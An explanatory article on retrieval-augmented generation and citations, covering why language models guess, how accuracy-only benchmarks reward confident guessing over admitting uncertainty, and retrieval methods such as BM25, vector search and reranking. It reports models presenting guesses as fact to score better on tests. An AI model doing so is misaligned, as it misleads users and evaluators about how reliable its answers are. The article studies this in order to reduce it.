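# Retrieval and citations in language model answers: how they reduce guessing, and how far a cited answer should be believed

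## Why language models guess and what outside sources change

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one word, or piece of a word, at a time. Its developers adjust billions of numbers inside it, called weights or parameters, until it predicts well how an enormous body of existing text continues. Further training turns it into an assistant that answers questions in conversation. The assistant can answer many questions without consulting an outside source, but it can also give a wrong answer in the same tone as a right one, so readers can't tell from the wording that it is wrong. Developers commonly address this in two ways. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, searches a collection of documents or the web and gives the model passages to answer from. Citations point readers to those passages so they can check the answer.

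A model's parametric memory is what it can recall without looking anything up, and is named after the parameters that store it. This memory has no index and keeps no reliable record of where a fact came from. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives an example of what happens at the limits of this memory. Researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at the company, and got three different titles, all wrong. They also asked for his birthday and got three wrong dates. A guess is an answer that a model gives as fact with little basis for it. A hallucination is a plausible statement that is false or has no basis in the model's sources. The two overlap but are not the same, since a guess can turn out to be right.

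### Rare facts in parametric memory

Language models learn facts only as a side effect of learning to predict text. Each stretch of training text nudges the model's weights slightly towards predicting that text. A fact that appears in thousands of documents, in many wordings, produces thousands of nudges in roughly the same direction, while a fact from a single obituary produces very few, and the nudges from other text can outweigh them. Accuracy on a fact therefore rises with the number of training documents that support it, a finding that *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites as the usual reason for adding retrieval. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, lists rare people and places, specialist knowledge, languages with little text online, and local history among the material that models store poorly. It reports that models often produce fluent false statements on such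 topics when they should express doubt.

Larger models are more accurate on rare facts, but equal gains in accuracy require ever larger increases in size. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) summarises earlier work in which accuracy on rare facts grew with the logarithm of model size, so multiplying the number of parameters by ten added about the same number of percentage points each time. This relation fitted one family of open models, BLOOM, almost perfectly.

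The effect of a subject's rarity also depends on the model. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compares three models on 600 entities from the database Wikidata, in three bands of popularity. Recall is the share of the known facts that a model produced, and precision is the share of its statements that were correct. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, recall rose from 24% on the least popular entities to 39% on the most popular, while precision stayed between 75% and 79%. The model mostly produced less about obscure subjects, but its statements were about as reliable as usual, with a fifth to a quarter failing the check. DeepSeek V3.2 had lower recall and precision on less popular entities, with precision of 51% against 63% on the popular ones. Llama 4 Scout recalled less than 9% of the known facts in every band. Rarity therefore doesn't always make a model's statements less accurate. The model may leave facts out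 instead of guessing, depending partly on how its developers trained and tested it.

### How training and testing reward the guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace guessing to two causes. The first lies in pretraining, the stage at which a model learns to predict text. They prove that errors would arise at this stage even if every training document were true.

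The proof turns the text generator into a judge of truth. A pretrained model assigns a probability to every plausible statement. Let |E| be the number of plausible false statements and |V| the number of valid ones, and let the judge accept a statement whenever the model's probability for it exceeds 1/|E|. Then test the judge on a mixture, half of it true statements from the training distribution and half of it false statements drawn at random. The theorem reads:

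error rate in generated text ≥ 2 × (the judge's error rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The term δ is the gap between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and their true total probability. Ordinary pretraining pushes this gap towards zero. The middle term is small for facts such as birthdays, where there are 364 wrong dates for each right one. The factor of 2 arises because a false statement that the judge wrongly accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test mixture but at least 1/|E| of the model's output. Where no pattern in the data separates true statements from false ones, the judge must often be wrong, so the generator must also produce errors.

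For arbitrary facts, the researchers can estimate roughly how often a model will be wrong. They use an estimator from Alan Turing, in which the share of observations that occur exactly once in a sample approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Capitals of countries appear many times, and models rarely get them wrong. The analysis uses a simplified setting and does not explain every error. Scholarly references usually appear in several places, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network is worse at storing titles than a database.

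Even so, false answers are not inevitable in the finished assistant. OpenAI points out that a model can decline when it is uncertain. It often guesses instead, and the second cause is that tests can reward guessing. Some tests give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On 1,000 questions where it has a 10% chance of being right, a model that always guesses would score about 100 points and make about 900 false statements, while a model that always declines would score zero.

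A penalty for errors changes the sum. Suppose that answering should pay only above some level of confidence t. The examiner then deducts t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. A model whose chance of being right is p earns on average

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

by answering, and this is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 points, and an answer held at 50% confidence earns 0.5 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 on average. Declining, at 0, is clearly better. The table works out a few other cases.

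| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Average score at 50% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −4 | −1 | 0.5 |

Most tests in use belong in the top row. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, and found that only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and it gave little.

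They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, though it made more than three times as many errors. When they instructed GPT-5-mini never to decline, its accuracy rose to 21.8% and its errors to 76.7%. The extra answers were right about one time in eleven, close to the 10% guess in the example above, but a ranking by accuracy would count them as an improvement.

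A second experiment tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of the time. Each model answered twice and declined if it judged the two answers inconsistent. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, this cut accuracy from 71% to 61% but raised its score under a one-point penalty for wrong answers from 0.43 to 0.52. A developer who selects by accuracy alone would reject the safeguard, which is good evidence that accuracy tables discourage caution. It is harder to say how much of the guessing in present models comes from this pressure, because the researchers did not compare versions of the same model trained under each kind of scoring.

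They propose stating the penalty in the question so that a model can adjust to it. Changing the wording may not be enough, though. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, found that small open models hardly changed how often they declined to answer when the stated threshold rose.

### What a retrieved passage changes

The other approach is to make guessing less necessary. The term retrieval-augmented generation comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020). The system it describes converts the question into a list of numbers and uses that list to find the closest matches among 21 million 100-word passages from Wikipedia. A language model with 400 million parameters then receives the question together with each of the best few passages. The system gives each passage a weight based on how well it matches the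 question. If one passage has a weight of 0.7 and makes an answer 90% likely, and another has a weight of 0.3 and makes it 20% likely, the answer gets a probability of 0.63 + 0.06 = 0.69. Later systems added the now-familiar final step of citing the passages to the reader.

The passages made up for much of what was missing from the model's memory. On Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, the RAG system matched the expected answer 44.5% of the time. Two versions of T5, an 11-billion-parameter model working without documents, scored 34.5% and 36.6%. In a separate task, people compared 452 pairs of generated quiz clues, one from the RAG system and one from the same kind of language model without retrieval. They judged the RAG clue more factual in 42.7% of pairs and the other clue more factual in 7.1%.

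Lewis and colleagues tested whether replacing a system's documents would change its answers without retraining the model. They listed 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018, and asked the system who held each one. With the 2016 copy of Wikipedia, it named 70% of the 2016 holders correctly, and with the 2018 copy it named 68% of the 2018 holders. With the wrong year's copy, accuracy fell to 12% or less. The answers followed the documents, which is desirable when the documents are right.

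The system still relied partly on parametric memory, however. On Natural Questions, it answered 11.8% of questions correctly when none of the retrieved passages contained the answer. A RAG system's answers mix parametric memory with retrieved text and do not show how much each contributed.

Retrieval helps language models most where their memory is weakest. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) gave ten models one retrieved paragraph per question and saw significant gains for the smaller ones. But the search step also struggles with obscure subjects, and *With Argus Eyes* argues that retrieval alone will not close the gap on rare facts until search systems can find them reliably.

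The basic steps are similar, but the systems have changed a lot since 2020. Lewis and colleagues' system searched a fixed copy of Wikipedia once per question. Current assistants can search the live web, and in many of them the model writes a query, reads the results, opens pages and revises the query, sometimes many times before it answers. Live search can find news published after the model was trained, but it can also return pages that nobody has vetted. Wikipedia at least has editors, though Lewis and colleagues warned that even Wikipedia, like any outside source, will probably never be entirely factual or free of bias.

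Search also doesn't remove the incentive to guess. Some answers can't be found, such as the birthday of a person who never made it public. Kalai and colleagues note that a test that counts only accuracy still rewards inventing a date over admitting that the search found nothing.

### Truth, support and confidence

The experiment on political offices included the question "Who is the President of Peru?" The answer was Pedro Pablo Kuczynski in December 2016 and Martín Vizcarra by December 2018. Suppose a reader asks in December 2018 and the system has only the 2016 copy of Wikipedia. It could answer "Kuczynski" and cite the 2016 article, which fully supports the answer even though it is now false. It could also answer "Vizcarra" correctly from parametric memory but cite the same article, which doesn't support that answer.

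Whether an answer is true is therefore a separate question from whether its source supports it. A source supports a claim when a careful reader would accept that the source states or implies it. An answer is grounded when all its claims follow from the sources given with it. A grounded answer can still be false, because its sources may be wrong or out of date, but the reader has specific sources to inspect, which an answer from memory does not provide.

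How confident to be in an answer is a question for both the model and the reader. The model's confidence should be calibrated, meaning that it matches the model's accuracy. If a model gives 100 answers at 80% confidence, about 80 of them should be right. If only 60 are right, the model is overconfident.

A perfectly calibrated model can still be useless, as it would be if all its answers were wrong and it gave each one 0% confidence. Calibration also has a more technical sense, which concerns the probabilities a model gives to pieces of text. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) uses this sense to show that good predictors of text should produce some falsehoods even under ideal conditions. The theorem on pretraining extends this result. Neither sense prevents an assistant from honestly reporting that it is only 30% sure, or from declining to answer.

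A reader's trust in a system is an attitude, the expectation that it will usually be right, whereas reliance is the behaviour of using what it says in a decision or a piece of work. A student may tell a survey that chatbots are untrustworthy and still paste an answer into an essay, while a librarian who thinks highly of the same chatbot may open every link to check it. Overreliance means accepting an answer that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but to measure reliance they have to give people both right and wrong answers and observe how they use them.

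## Finding the right passages

Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant, "How many weeks of parental leave do employees get, and does it cover adoption?" The answer is somewhere in a large collection of handbooks, policies and staff notices. The assistant can't give the whole collection to the language model, so it has to pick out a few passages. Most systems split the documents into passages and index them ahead of time. When a question arrives, they search the index, often re-sort the results with a slower but more accurate method, and pass the best few to the model.

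### Splitting and indexing the documents

A passage has to be long enough to make sense on its own. "This rises to 26 weeks for twins" is of little use to the model without the sentence before it. Longer passages keep more of the surrounding text but also include material unrelated to the question. Developers measure passages in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a model processes, and 100 tokens are roughly 75 English words.

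*Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) compares passage sizes on chemistry texts. Passages of 128 tokens did worse than longer ones, and the gains levelled off at medium to large sizes. Bennani and Moslonka (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of Chunking Strategies for Reliable Question Answering*, tried sizes from 50 to 500 tokens on questions about Wikipedia and recommend 150 to 300. Splitting at the ends of sentences also worked better than cutting after a fixed number of tokens. They found no measurable benefit from a 20% overlap between neighbouring passages, which makes the index 25% larger. Many developers use overlap in case a cut separates a rule from its exception.

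*A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (Shaukat, Adnan and Kuhn, 2026) tested 36 ways of splitting documents. Groups of two paragraphs did best, and a fixed-length baseline that cut the text every 100 characters scored about half as well. Since 100 characters is little more than one printed line, the gap is weak evidence against fixed lengths of a sensible size.

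Some systems search short pieces of text and then give the model a longer passage around the best match. *Pursuing Best Industrial Practices for Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Medical Domain* (2026) describes a version in which the searched pieces are half as long as the passages the model receives.

The index saves the system from reading the whole collection for every question. A keyword index lists the passages that contain each word, like the index of a book. A vector index stores a list of numbers for each passage. Keeping the title and date with each passage also helps. In *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research*, Meng, Ou and colleagues (2026) put the document's title at the start of every passage to supply some context.

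### Keyword search

The standard method of keyword scoring is BM25, which dates from the 1990s. It gives a passage points for each word of the question that the passage contains, and adds them up:

score = sum over question words of IDF × f × (k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁ × (1 − b + b × L/A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and A is the average length of a passage. IDF, or inverse document frequency, makes rare words count for more. If n of the N passages in the collection contain the word, then

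IDF = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

In a collection of 10,000 passages, a word like "employees" that occurs in 5,000 of them has an IDF of 0.69. If "adoption" occurs in only 20, its IDF is 6.19, so it counts about nine times as much.

The setting k₁ controls how much repeating a word raises a passage's score. With k₁ = 0.9, in a passage of average length, a word that occurs ten times adds only 1.74 times as much to the score as a word that occurs once. With k₁ = 25, it adds 7.4 times as much. The setting b, between 0 and 1, controls how much BM25 lowers the scores of long passages, which are more likely to contain the search words because of their length.

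The usual settings, k₁ = 0.9 and b = 0.4, suit short passages and can do badly on long documents, which has made keyword search look worse than it is. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) is a test of 830 hard research questions with a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents averaging more than 5,000 words each. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, rescored the original results for OpenAI's GPT-5 and got 58.3% correct with BM25 and 73.0% with vector search. Their own BM25 system used k₁ = 25, b = 1 and much longer lists of results, and GPT-5 reached 74.6% with it. In a separate trial on 100 questions with GPT-5.4, changing only the two settings raised accuracy from 64% to 82%. They chose the settings on questions from the same test, so some of that gain may not carry over to other collections.

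### Vector search

Vector search can match "parental leave" with "time off for new mothers and fathers", which BM25 can't do because the two phrases share no words. It uses an embedding model, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector or embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Each list usually has several hundred to a few thousand numbers. The system compares a question with a passage by multiplying their lists number by number and adding up the results, which gives the dot product.

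If each list had only two numbers, the question might be represented by (0.6, 0.8) and the passage about new parents by (0.8, 0.6). Their dot product is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96. For a passage about office parking, represented by (0.8, −0.6), the dot product with the question would be 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, show what each method misses. They wrote 50,000 short profiles of what people like, and questions such as "Who likes Hawaiian pizza?", each with two matching profiles. BM25 was nearly perfect. Leading embedding models struggled to get even a fifth of the matching profiles into their first 100 results. In a smaller version of the test, they replaced the words in the profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses". BM25's score fell by more than 89%, and one leading embedding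 model's score fell by 39%.

They also prove that the length of the vectors limits what a search can return. Suppose that for every possible set of k passages out of n, some question should rank exactly that set on top, with dot products at least 2γ higher than those of all other passages. Questions that call for different sets must then have vectors at least 2γ apart, and only so many such vectors fit into d dimensions (lists of d numbers):

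number of possible sets ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

For a million passages, sets of 100 and γ = 0.1, each vector needs at least 425 numbers. Many models use more than that, but the bound is only a minimum, and real models perform far worse than it allows. In a version of the test with 46 profiles, 12 numbers per profile are enough in principle, yet none of the embedding models solved it. People don't ask for every possible combination of passages, so it is unclear how often the limit matters in ordinary use.

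### Choosing a method or combining them

Which method works better can depend on how a question is worded. In *Embeddings vs. Grep*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched software projects for the file that a described change would affect. One description of a change to pandas, a data analysis library, used the code's own terms. BM25 ranked the right file first and vector search ranked it seventh. The programmer's original title for the same change included the words "DOC" and "docs", which drew BM25 towards documentation files, so BM25 ranked the right file eighth, while vector search ranked it first. The researchers tried several ways to predict which method would work better on a given question, including asking language models, but none worked.

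Many systems therefore run both searches and merge the results. Reciprocal rank fusion uses only a passage's rank in each list, and gives it 1/(60 + rank) points per list. A passage ranked fourth on both lists scores 2/64 = 0.0313, slightly more than a passage ranked first on one and tenth on the other, which scores 1/61 + 1/70 = 0.0307. The alternative is to rescale both sets of search scores to run from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average.

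Chauhan and Agarwal (2026), in *The Fusion Tax*, compared these methods on seven collections. Their weighted average gave 70% of the weight to vector search. The scores below range from 0 to 1 and are higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results.

| Collection | BM25 | Vector search | Rank fusion | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific claims | 0.665 | 0.720 | 0.715 | 0.731 |
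| Finance questions | 0.236 | 0.385 | 0.367 | 0.409 |
| Nutrition and medicine | 0.325 | 0.337 | 0.357 | 0.355 |
| Arguments | 0.414 | 0.595 | 0.555 | 0.603 |
| Scientific citations | 0.158 | 0.197 | 0.195 | 0.207 |
| COVID-19 research | 0.656 | 0.666 | 0.801 | 0.717 |
| Duplicate questions | 0.789 | 0.888 | 0.870 | 0.900 |

On average, the weighted average beat vector search on all seven collections. Rank fusion, which most of the surveyed software documentation recommends, beat vector search only on the two collections where BM25 and vector search were about equally good. On 8% to 21% of individual questions, even the weighted average ranked relevant documents lower than vector search alone did.

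However, keyword search sometimes outperforms vector search. *Hybrid Retrieval for Government Scheme Search in English and Marathi* (2026) reports mean reciprocal rank, the average of a score that is 1 if the first right document is at the top of the results, 1/2 if it is second, and so on. The keyword method BM25 scored 0.864, two embedding models scored 0.663 and 0.655, and the best combination scored 0.879. A combination is a sensible default, but developers need test questions from their own collection to decide how much weight to give each method.

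### Reranking and choosing how many passages to pass on

An embedding model converts each passage into a vector before anyone asks a question. A reranker processes the question and the passage together, so it can pick up details that are lost when the two are encoded separately. It is too slow to run on a whole collection, so systems apply it only to the top results of the first search.

Meng and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, BM25 search over passages from BrowseComp-Plus. The model answered 57.2% of questions correctly without reranking, 63.1% when a reranker re-sorted the first 10 results of each search, and 68.9% when it re-sorted the first 50. The model also made fewer searches, 27.6 per question instead of 31.0. But a reranker can only reorder what the first search found. If the adoption policy is in 300th place and the reranker re-sorts only the first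 50 passages, it can't move the policy up.

The system then passes the top k passages to the model. Recall at k is the share of relevant passages that appear in the top k. For questions that need just one passage, it is the share of questions for which that passage is in the top k. Recall never falls as k rises, but each extra passage gives the model more text to process and is less likely to be relevant than the ones before it.

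The right k also depends on passage length. *Enhancing Retrieval Augmented Generation with Hierarchical Text Segmentation Chunking* (2025) kept the total at roughly 4,000 to 5,000 tokens by using 20 passages of 256 tokens, 8 of 512, 4 of 1,024 or 2 of 2,048. Using more, shorter passages can cover more documents but keeps less of the text around each match.

Bennani and Moslonka varied the total length of the retrieved passages from 500 to 10,000 tokens, using a model with 8 billion parameters. Answers matched the expected wording most often at about 2,500 tokens, or ten passages of 250. At 10,000 tokens, answers scored 4% to 5% lower on similarity in meaning to the expected answers, possibly because irrelevant passages distracted the model. The model also declined to answer about 11% of the time, compared with 30% at 500 tokens. The best total differs between models, so 2,500 is only a starting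 point.

### How retrieval limits accuracy

Suppose the search finds the right passage for 85% of questions. The model answers correctly 95% of the time with the passage, and 20% of the time without it, from memory or by a lucky guess. Overall accuracy is

0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.8375

or 83.75%. The table shows what happens when the search or the model improves.

| | Right passage found | Accuracy with it | Overall accuracy |
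|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 85% | 95% | 83.75% |
| Better search | 95% | 95% | 91.25% |
| Better use of the passage | 85% | 99% | 87.15% |
| Perfect use of the passage | 85% | 100% | 88% |
| Perfect search | 100% | 95% | 95% |

Improving the model by one percentage point raises overall accuracy by 0.85 points, compared with 0.75 for the search. But the search has 15 points left to gain, and the model has only 5. Search matters less when the model already knows the subject. If the model could answer 70% of questions without the passage, each one-point improvement in search would add only 0.25 points.

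BrowseComp-Plus reports an extreme case of poor search leading to wrong answers. Chen and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 a BM25 search with the usual settings. The model's searches found 16.4% of the documents needed, and it answered 14.6% of the questions correctly. When the researchers instead gave the model all the supporting documents, it answered 93.5% correctly.

### Letting the model search repeatedly

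One search is often enough for a simple question about a well-indexed collection, but it works badly when the question doesn't contain the words or names that would lead to the answer. When Chen and colleagues used each full BrowseComp-Plus question as a single query, their best embedding model returned only 14.5% of the needed documents in the first five results. With the same embedding model, GPT-5 made about 22 searches per question, which together returned 79% of the needed documents.

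A model that searches repeatedly can revise its query when the results are off-topic or contain a new clue. For example, the passage on parental leave might mention that a separate "family formation policy" covers adoption. The model can then search for that name, which the employee didn't know.

Meng and colleagues found that language models search with strings of keywords and quoted phrases rather than the ordinary questions people ask. One search for a football match included `"90+7" attendance 61700`. Such queries suit BM25, but many embedding models were trained on ordinary questions, and rewriting the queries as ordinary questions significantly improved vector search. Hagen, Mothe and colleagues write in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, a report on a 2025 research seminar, that the format of search results may also be a poor fit for language models, because retrieval models were originally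 built for human users.

The system also needs a rule for when to stop searching. Hsu and colleagues told the model to refine a query only when it had a new clue, and to answer as soon as it had enough evidence. After 210 seconds, the software blocked further searches and told the model to answer within the remaining 90. Raising the limit from five minutes to an hour improved accuracy only from 82% to 83% on 100 questions. Meng and colleagues instead let GPT-5.2 take up to 100 steps. It reached that limit on 354 of 830 questions, and they scored those 354 as wrong. The full run cost roughly $1,000 to $2,000.

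With Hsu and colleagues' system, GPT-5.5 answered 83.1% of the questions correctly. It averaged 13.5 searches and 5 document readings per question, at a cost of about 35 cents. DeepSeek V4 Flash answered 68.1% correctly, with 26 searches per question at a cost of about 3.5 cents.

More searching doesn't help if the model follows the wrong lead. Hsu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching for details about a mistaken candidate, while GPT-5.5 would drop it and return to the clues in the question. A model can also overlook documents the search has found. When Hsu and colleagues raised the number of results per search from 5 to 1,000, the share of needed documents in the results rose from 70.5% to 95.8%, but the share the model looked at, even as a short excerpt, never rose above 75%.

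The software around the model can matter as much as the search method. *Is Grep All You Need?* (Sen, Kasturi and colleagues, 2026) compared exact text matching with vector search on 116 questions about long conversations. When results went straight to the model, text matching scored higher with every combination of model and software. But Claude Opus 4.6 scored 93.1% with text matching in one program, Chronos, and 76.7% in another. Chronos began each run with 15 results from vector search, so its text-matching scores don't come from text matching alone.

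### What a failed search looks like

The employee may not notice that a search has failed, because the model can write a fluent answer from whatever passages it received. Asked about paid parental leave, it might clearly and accurately explain the rules for unpaid leave. The two subjects share most of their vocabulary and are close together in vector search, so the system can easily retrieve the wrong passages without the employee noticing.

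An outdated document is even harder to spot. If the 2023 handbook gave 16 weeks and the current one gives 20, the two passages may be identical except for the number. BM25 and vector search will score them almost equally, since neither method accounts for which document is in force. A system that stores dates can filter out old versions or rank the newest first, if someone has recorded the dates correctly.

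The assistant might also give the number of weeks and say nothing about adoption, or assume the same rule applies to it. *StratRAG* (2026) shows how this can happen on 200 questions that need several documents. Combined keyword and vector search had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.93, so one of the needed documents usually ranked first. But the first two results contained only 70% of the needed documents, and the first five contained 90.5%. Searching separately for each half of the question makes the half with the stronger match less likely to crowd out the other.

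In all these cases, the developer can find the fault by looking at the passages the model received. If the right passage is missing, they can add it by hand and ask again. If the model then answers correctly, the problem was probably the search.

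## Making the model answer from the passages and not from memory

A language model can receive the right passage and still give the wrong answer. Suppose a country raised its statutory parental leave from 16 weeks to 20 last year. The search finds a passage with the new figure, but thousands of older documents in the training data gave 16. The model calculates the probability of each possible next word from the passage, the question and its weights. The passage makes "20" more likely, the weights make "16" more likely, and no separate step checks which is right. Researchers call this disagreement between the passage and the weights a knowledge conflict.

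### Which source models follow

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) swapped names in passages so that the text conflicted with the model's memory. In a passage about the United States declaring war on Germany in 1917, they replaced "Germany" with "Taiwan" and asked whom the United States fought in the First World War. The model still answered "Germany".

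They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly with the original passage, and calculated a memorisation ratio:

memorisation ratio = original answers / (original answers + substituted answers)

A model that gave the original answer 20 times and the substituted one 60 times would have a ratio of 25%, or 20 out of 80. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the ratio rose from below 15% for a model with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion. Models also relied more on memory if they had been trained on questions paired with poorly matched passages.

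Later experiments often found the opposite. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, recounts one in which models followed fluent, purpose-written false passages about 96% of the time. Swapping a name can make a passage incoherent, because the rest of the text still fits the original answer. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Tug-of-War Between Knowledge*, mention this as a possible reason models are less likely to follow such passages. The two experiments also used different models, so coherence may not explain the whole difference.

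In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured how often models follow a wrong passage and how often they reject a right one. They altered the answers in documents for 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. When OpenAI's GPT-4o knew the answer and the passage was wrong, it followed the passage 61% of the time and kept its own answer 33% of the time. When only the passage was right, it followed the passage 90% of the time. Claude Opus followed wrong passages only 31% of the time but accepted right ones as often as GPT-4o did, so a model can resist more wrong passages without rejecting more right ones.

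Jeripity Venkata tested newer models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. In the first trial, each question came after one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In the second, the model answered from memory and then received the false sentence with a note that a new source disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, Jeripity Venkata instructed the model to use its own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often the models followed the false sentence. "Famous" and "obscure" refer to the top and bottom thirds of the subjects by Wikipedia page views.

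| Model | False sentence alone, famous | After answering first, obscure | After answering first, famous | Told to use own knowledge, all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.7% | 95.3% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.7% | 94.6% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.3% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 94.0% | 64.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 72.0% | 84.6% | 53.8% | 50.6% |

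A model that followed the false sentence was not always giving up a right answer, since GPT-5.5 answered only 62% of the 450 questions correctly from memory and the other models answered fewer correctly. About a quarter of DeepSeek V3's replies in the second trial took neither side, so its low figures there don't mean it usually kept its first answer.

### Familiar facts and plausible passages

For most of these models, a subject's fame made little difference when the false sentence came alone. It mattered more once the model had stated an answer, because that answer became part of the text the model was continuing. Likewise, when someone pastes a correction into a conversation, the model may be slower to accept it on a well-known subject, even if the correction is right.

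Wu and colleagues measured familiarity by the probability a model gave to its own answer. For every 10-point increase in that probability, the model was 1 to 4.5 points less likely to follow the passage, depending on the subject.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that models were less likely to change their answers to match a supplied passage on facts that change over time, and that changeability predicted this better than popularity did. This is a problem because people most need an up-to-date source for such facts. Jeripity Venkata found no such effect from the number of edits to a subject's Wikidata entry. But the study's questions mostly concerned settled facts, such as who directed a film, and an edit to the entry rarely means that such a fact has changed.

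Models are also less likely to follow a far-fetched passage. *ClashEval* tested GPT-4o on the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for treating agitation. The right answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o answered 20 mg from memory. It adopted a false dose of 45 mg from an altered passage, but went back to 20 mg when the passage gave 300 mg. Llama 4 Maverick likewise rejected a sentence saying that an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE was the father of the American senator Rand Paul. Plausible errors are more dangerous, since readers are also less likely to notice them.

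*Task Matters* (Sun, Bai and Dredze, 2025) tested plausibility with longer passages and multiple-choice questions. The researchers told GPT-5.2 to answer from its own knowledge and counted the answer it consistently gave without a passage as correct. It scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the contradiction was plausible. GPT-5.5 resisted false sentences far better under a similar instruction in Jeripity Venkata's test, but that instruction included a warning about errors, and a single unsupported sentence is easier to dismiss than a realistic passage.

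### Instructions, quotations and training

The simplest way to make a model answer from the passages is to tell it to. Wu and colleagues compared three instructions on GPT-4. The strict one told it to "only respond with information presented in the context", and the loose one allowed it to use reasonable judgement. With the loose instruction, GPT-4 followed passages less often, especially when it was confident in its own answer.

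When told to use only the document, all five models in Jeripity Venkata's study followed its false sentence every time. Sun and colleagues found such instructions less reliable. Even when they told GPT-5.2 to rely only on the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with an implausible passage that contradicted its memory than with one that matched it. Their questions often required the model to paraphrase or infer, which gave it more opportunity to fall back on memory.

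Developers can also ask the model to quote the relevant sentence before answering. Two experiments by Sun and colleagues support this indirectly. In one, contradictions between the passage and the models' memory made little difference when the models only had to copy out the sentence that answered the question. In the other, repeating a passage several times made models more accurate at answering from it, and worked about as well as adding a written explanation of why the passage was right. Quoting combines copying with repetition, but neither experiment tested asking a model to quote and then answer. Quoting could also make a model more likely to accept an error in the passage, since the models' remaining mistakes tended to favour whichever answer appeared most often.

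Training can teach a model to give passages more weight. Longpre and colleagues added passages with swapped answers to the training data and counted the swapped answers as correct. The model's memorised answer was then sometimes wrong, so it could do well only by reading the passage. The added examples equalled about a quarter of the original training set. The memorisation ratio fell from 29.5% to 2.6% on the training questions and from 9.3% to 0.6% on a separate set of news questions.

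With unaltered passages, the model also became more accurate on unfamiliar questions. Its accuracy rose from 32.9% to 40.0% on questions whose answers had not appeared in training, and from 21.4% to 25.8% on the news questions. It fell from 70.9% to 64.9% on the training questions, as one would expect if the model was relying less on memorised answers.

Other researchers have tried adjusting the attention heads that seem to carry memory or context. Attention heads are parts of the network that control how information passes between positions in the text. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work in which heads switched roles when the conflict between memory and context changed slightly. Adjusting a single head may therefore not reliably steer the model towards either source.

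### Context-aware decoding

Context-aware decoding needs no extra training. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, run the model twice for every token it writes, once with the passage and once without. The run without the passage shows what the model would write from memory, and the software favours tokens that the passage has made more likely. Each possible next token gets the score

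score = (probability with the passage)^(1+a) / (probability without the passage)^a

The software then divides each score by the total so that the results add up to 1. The setting a controls the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

In the parental leave example, suppose the model gives "20" a probability of 0.6 and "16" a probability of 0.4 with the passage. Without the passage, it gives "20" only 0.1 and "16" the other 0.9. With a = 1, the scores are

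- for "20": 0.6² / 0.1 = 3.6
- for "16": 0.4² / 0.9 ≈ 0.178

The adjusted probability of "20" is 3.6 / (3.6 + 0.178), or about 95%. With a = 0.5 it would be about 85%.

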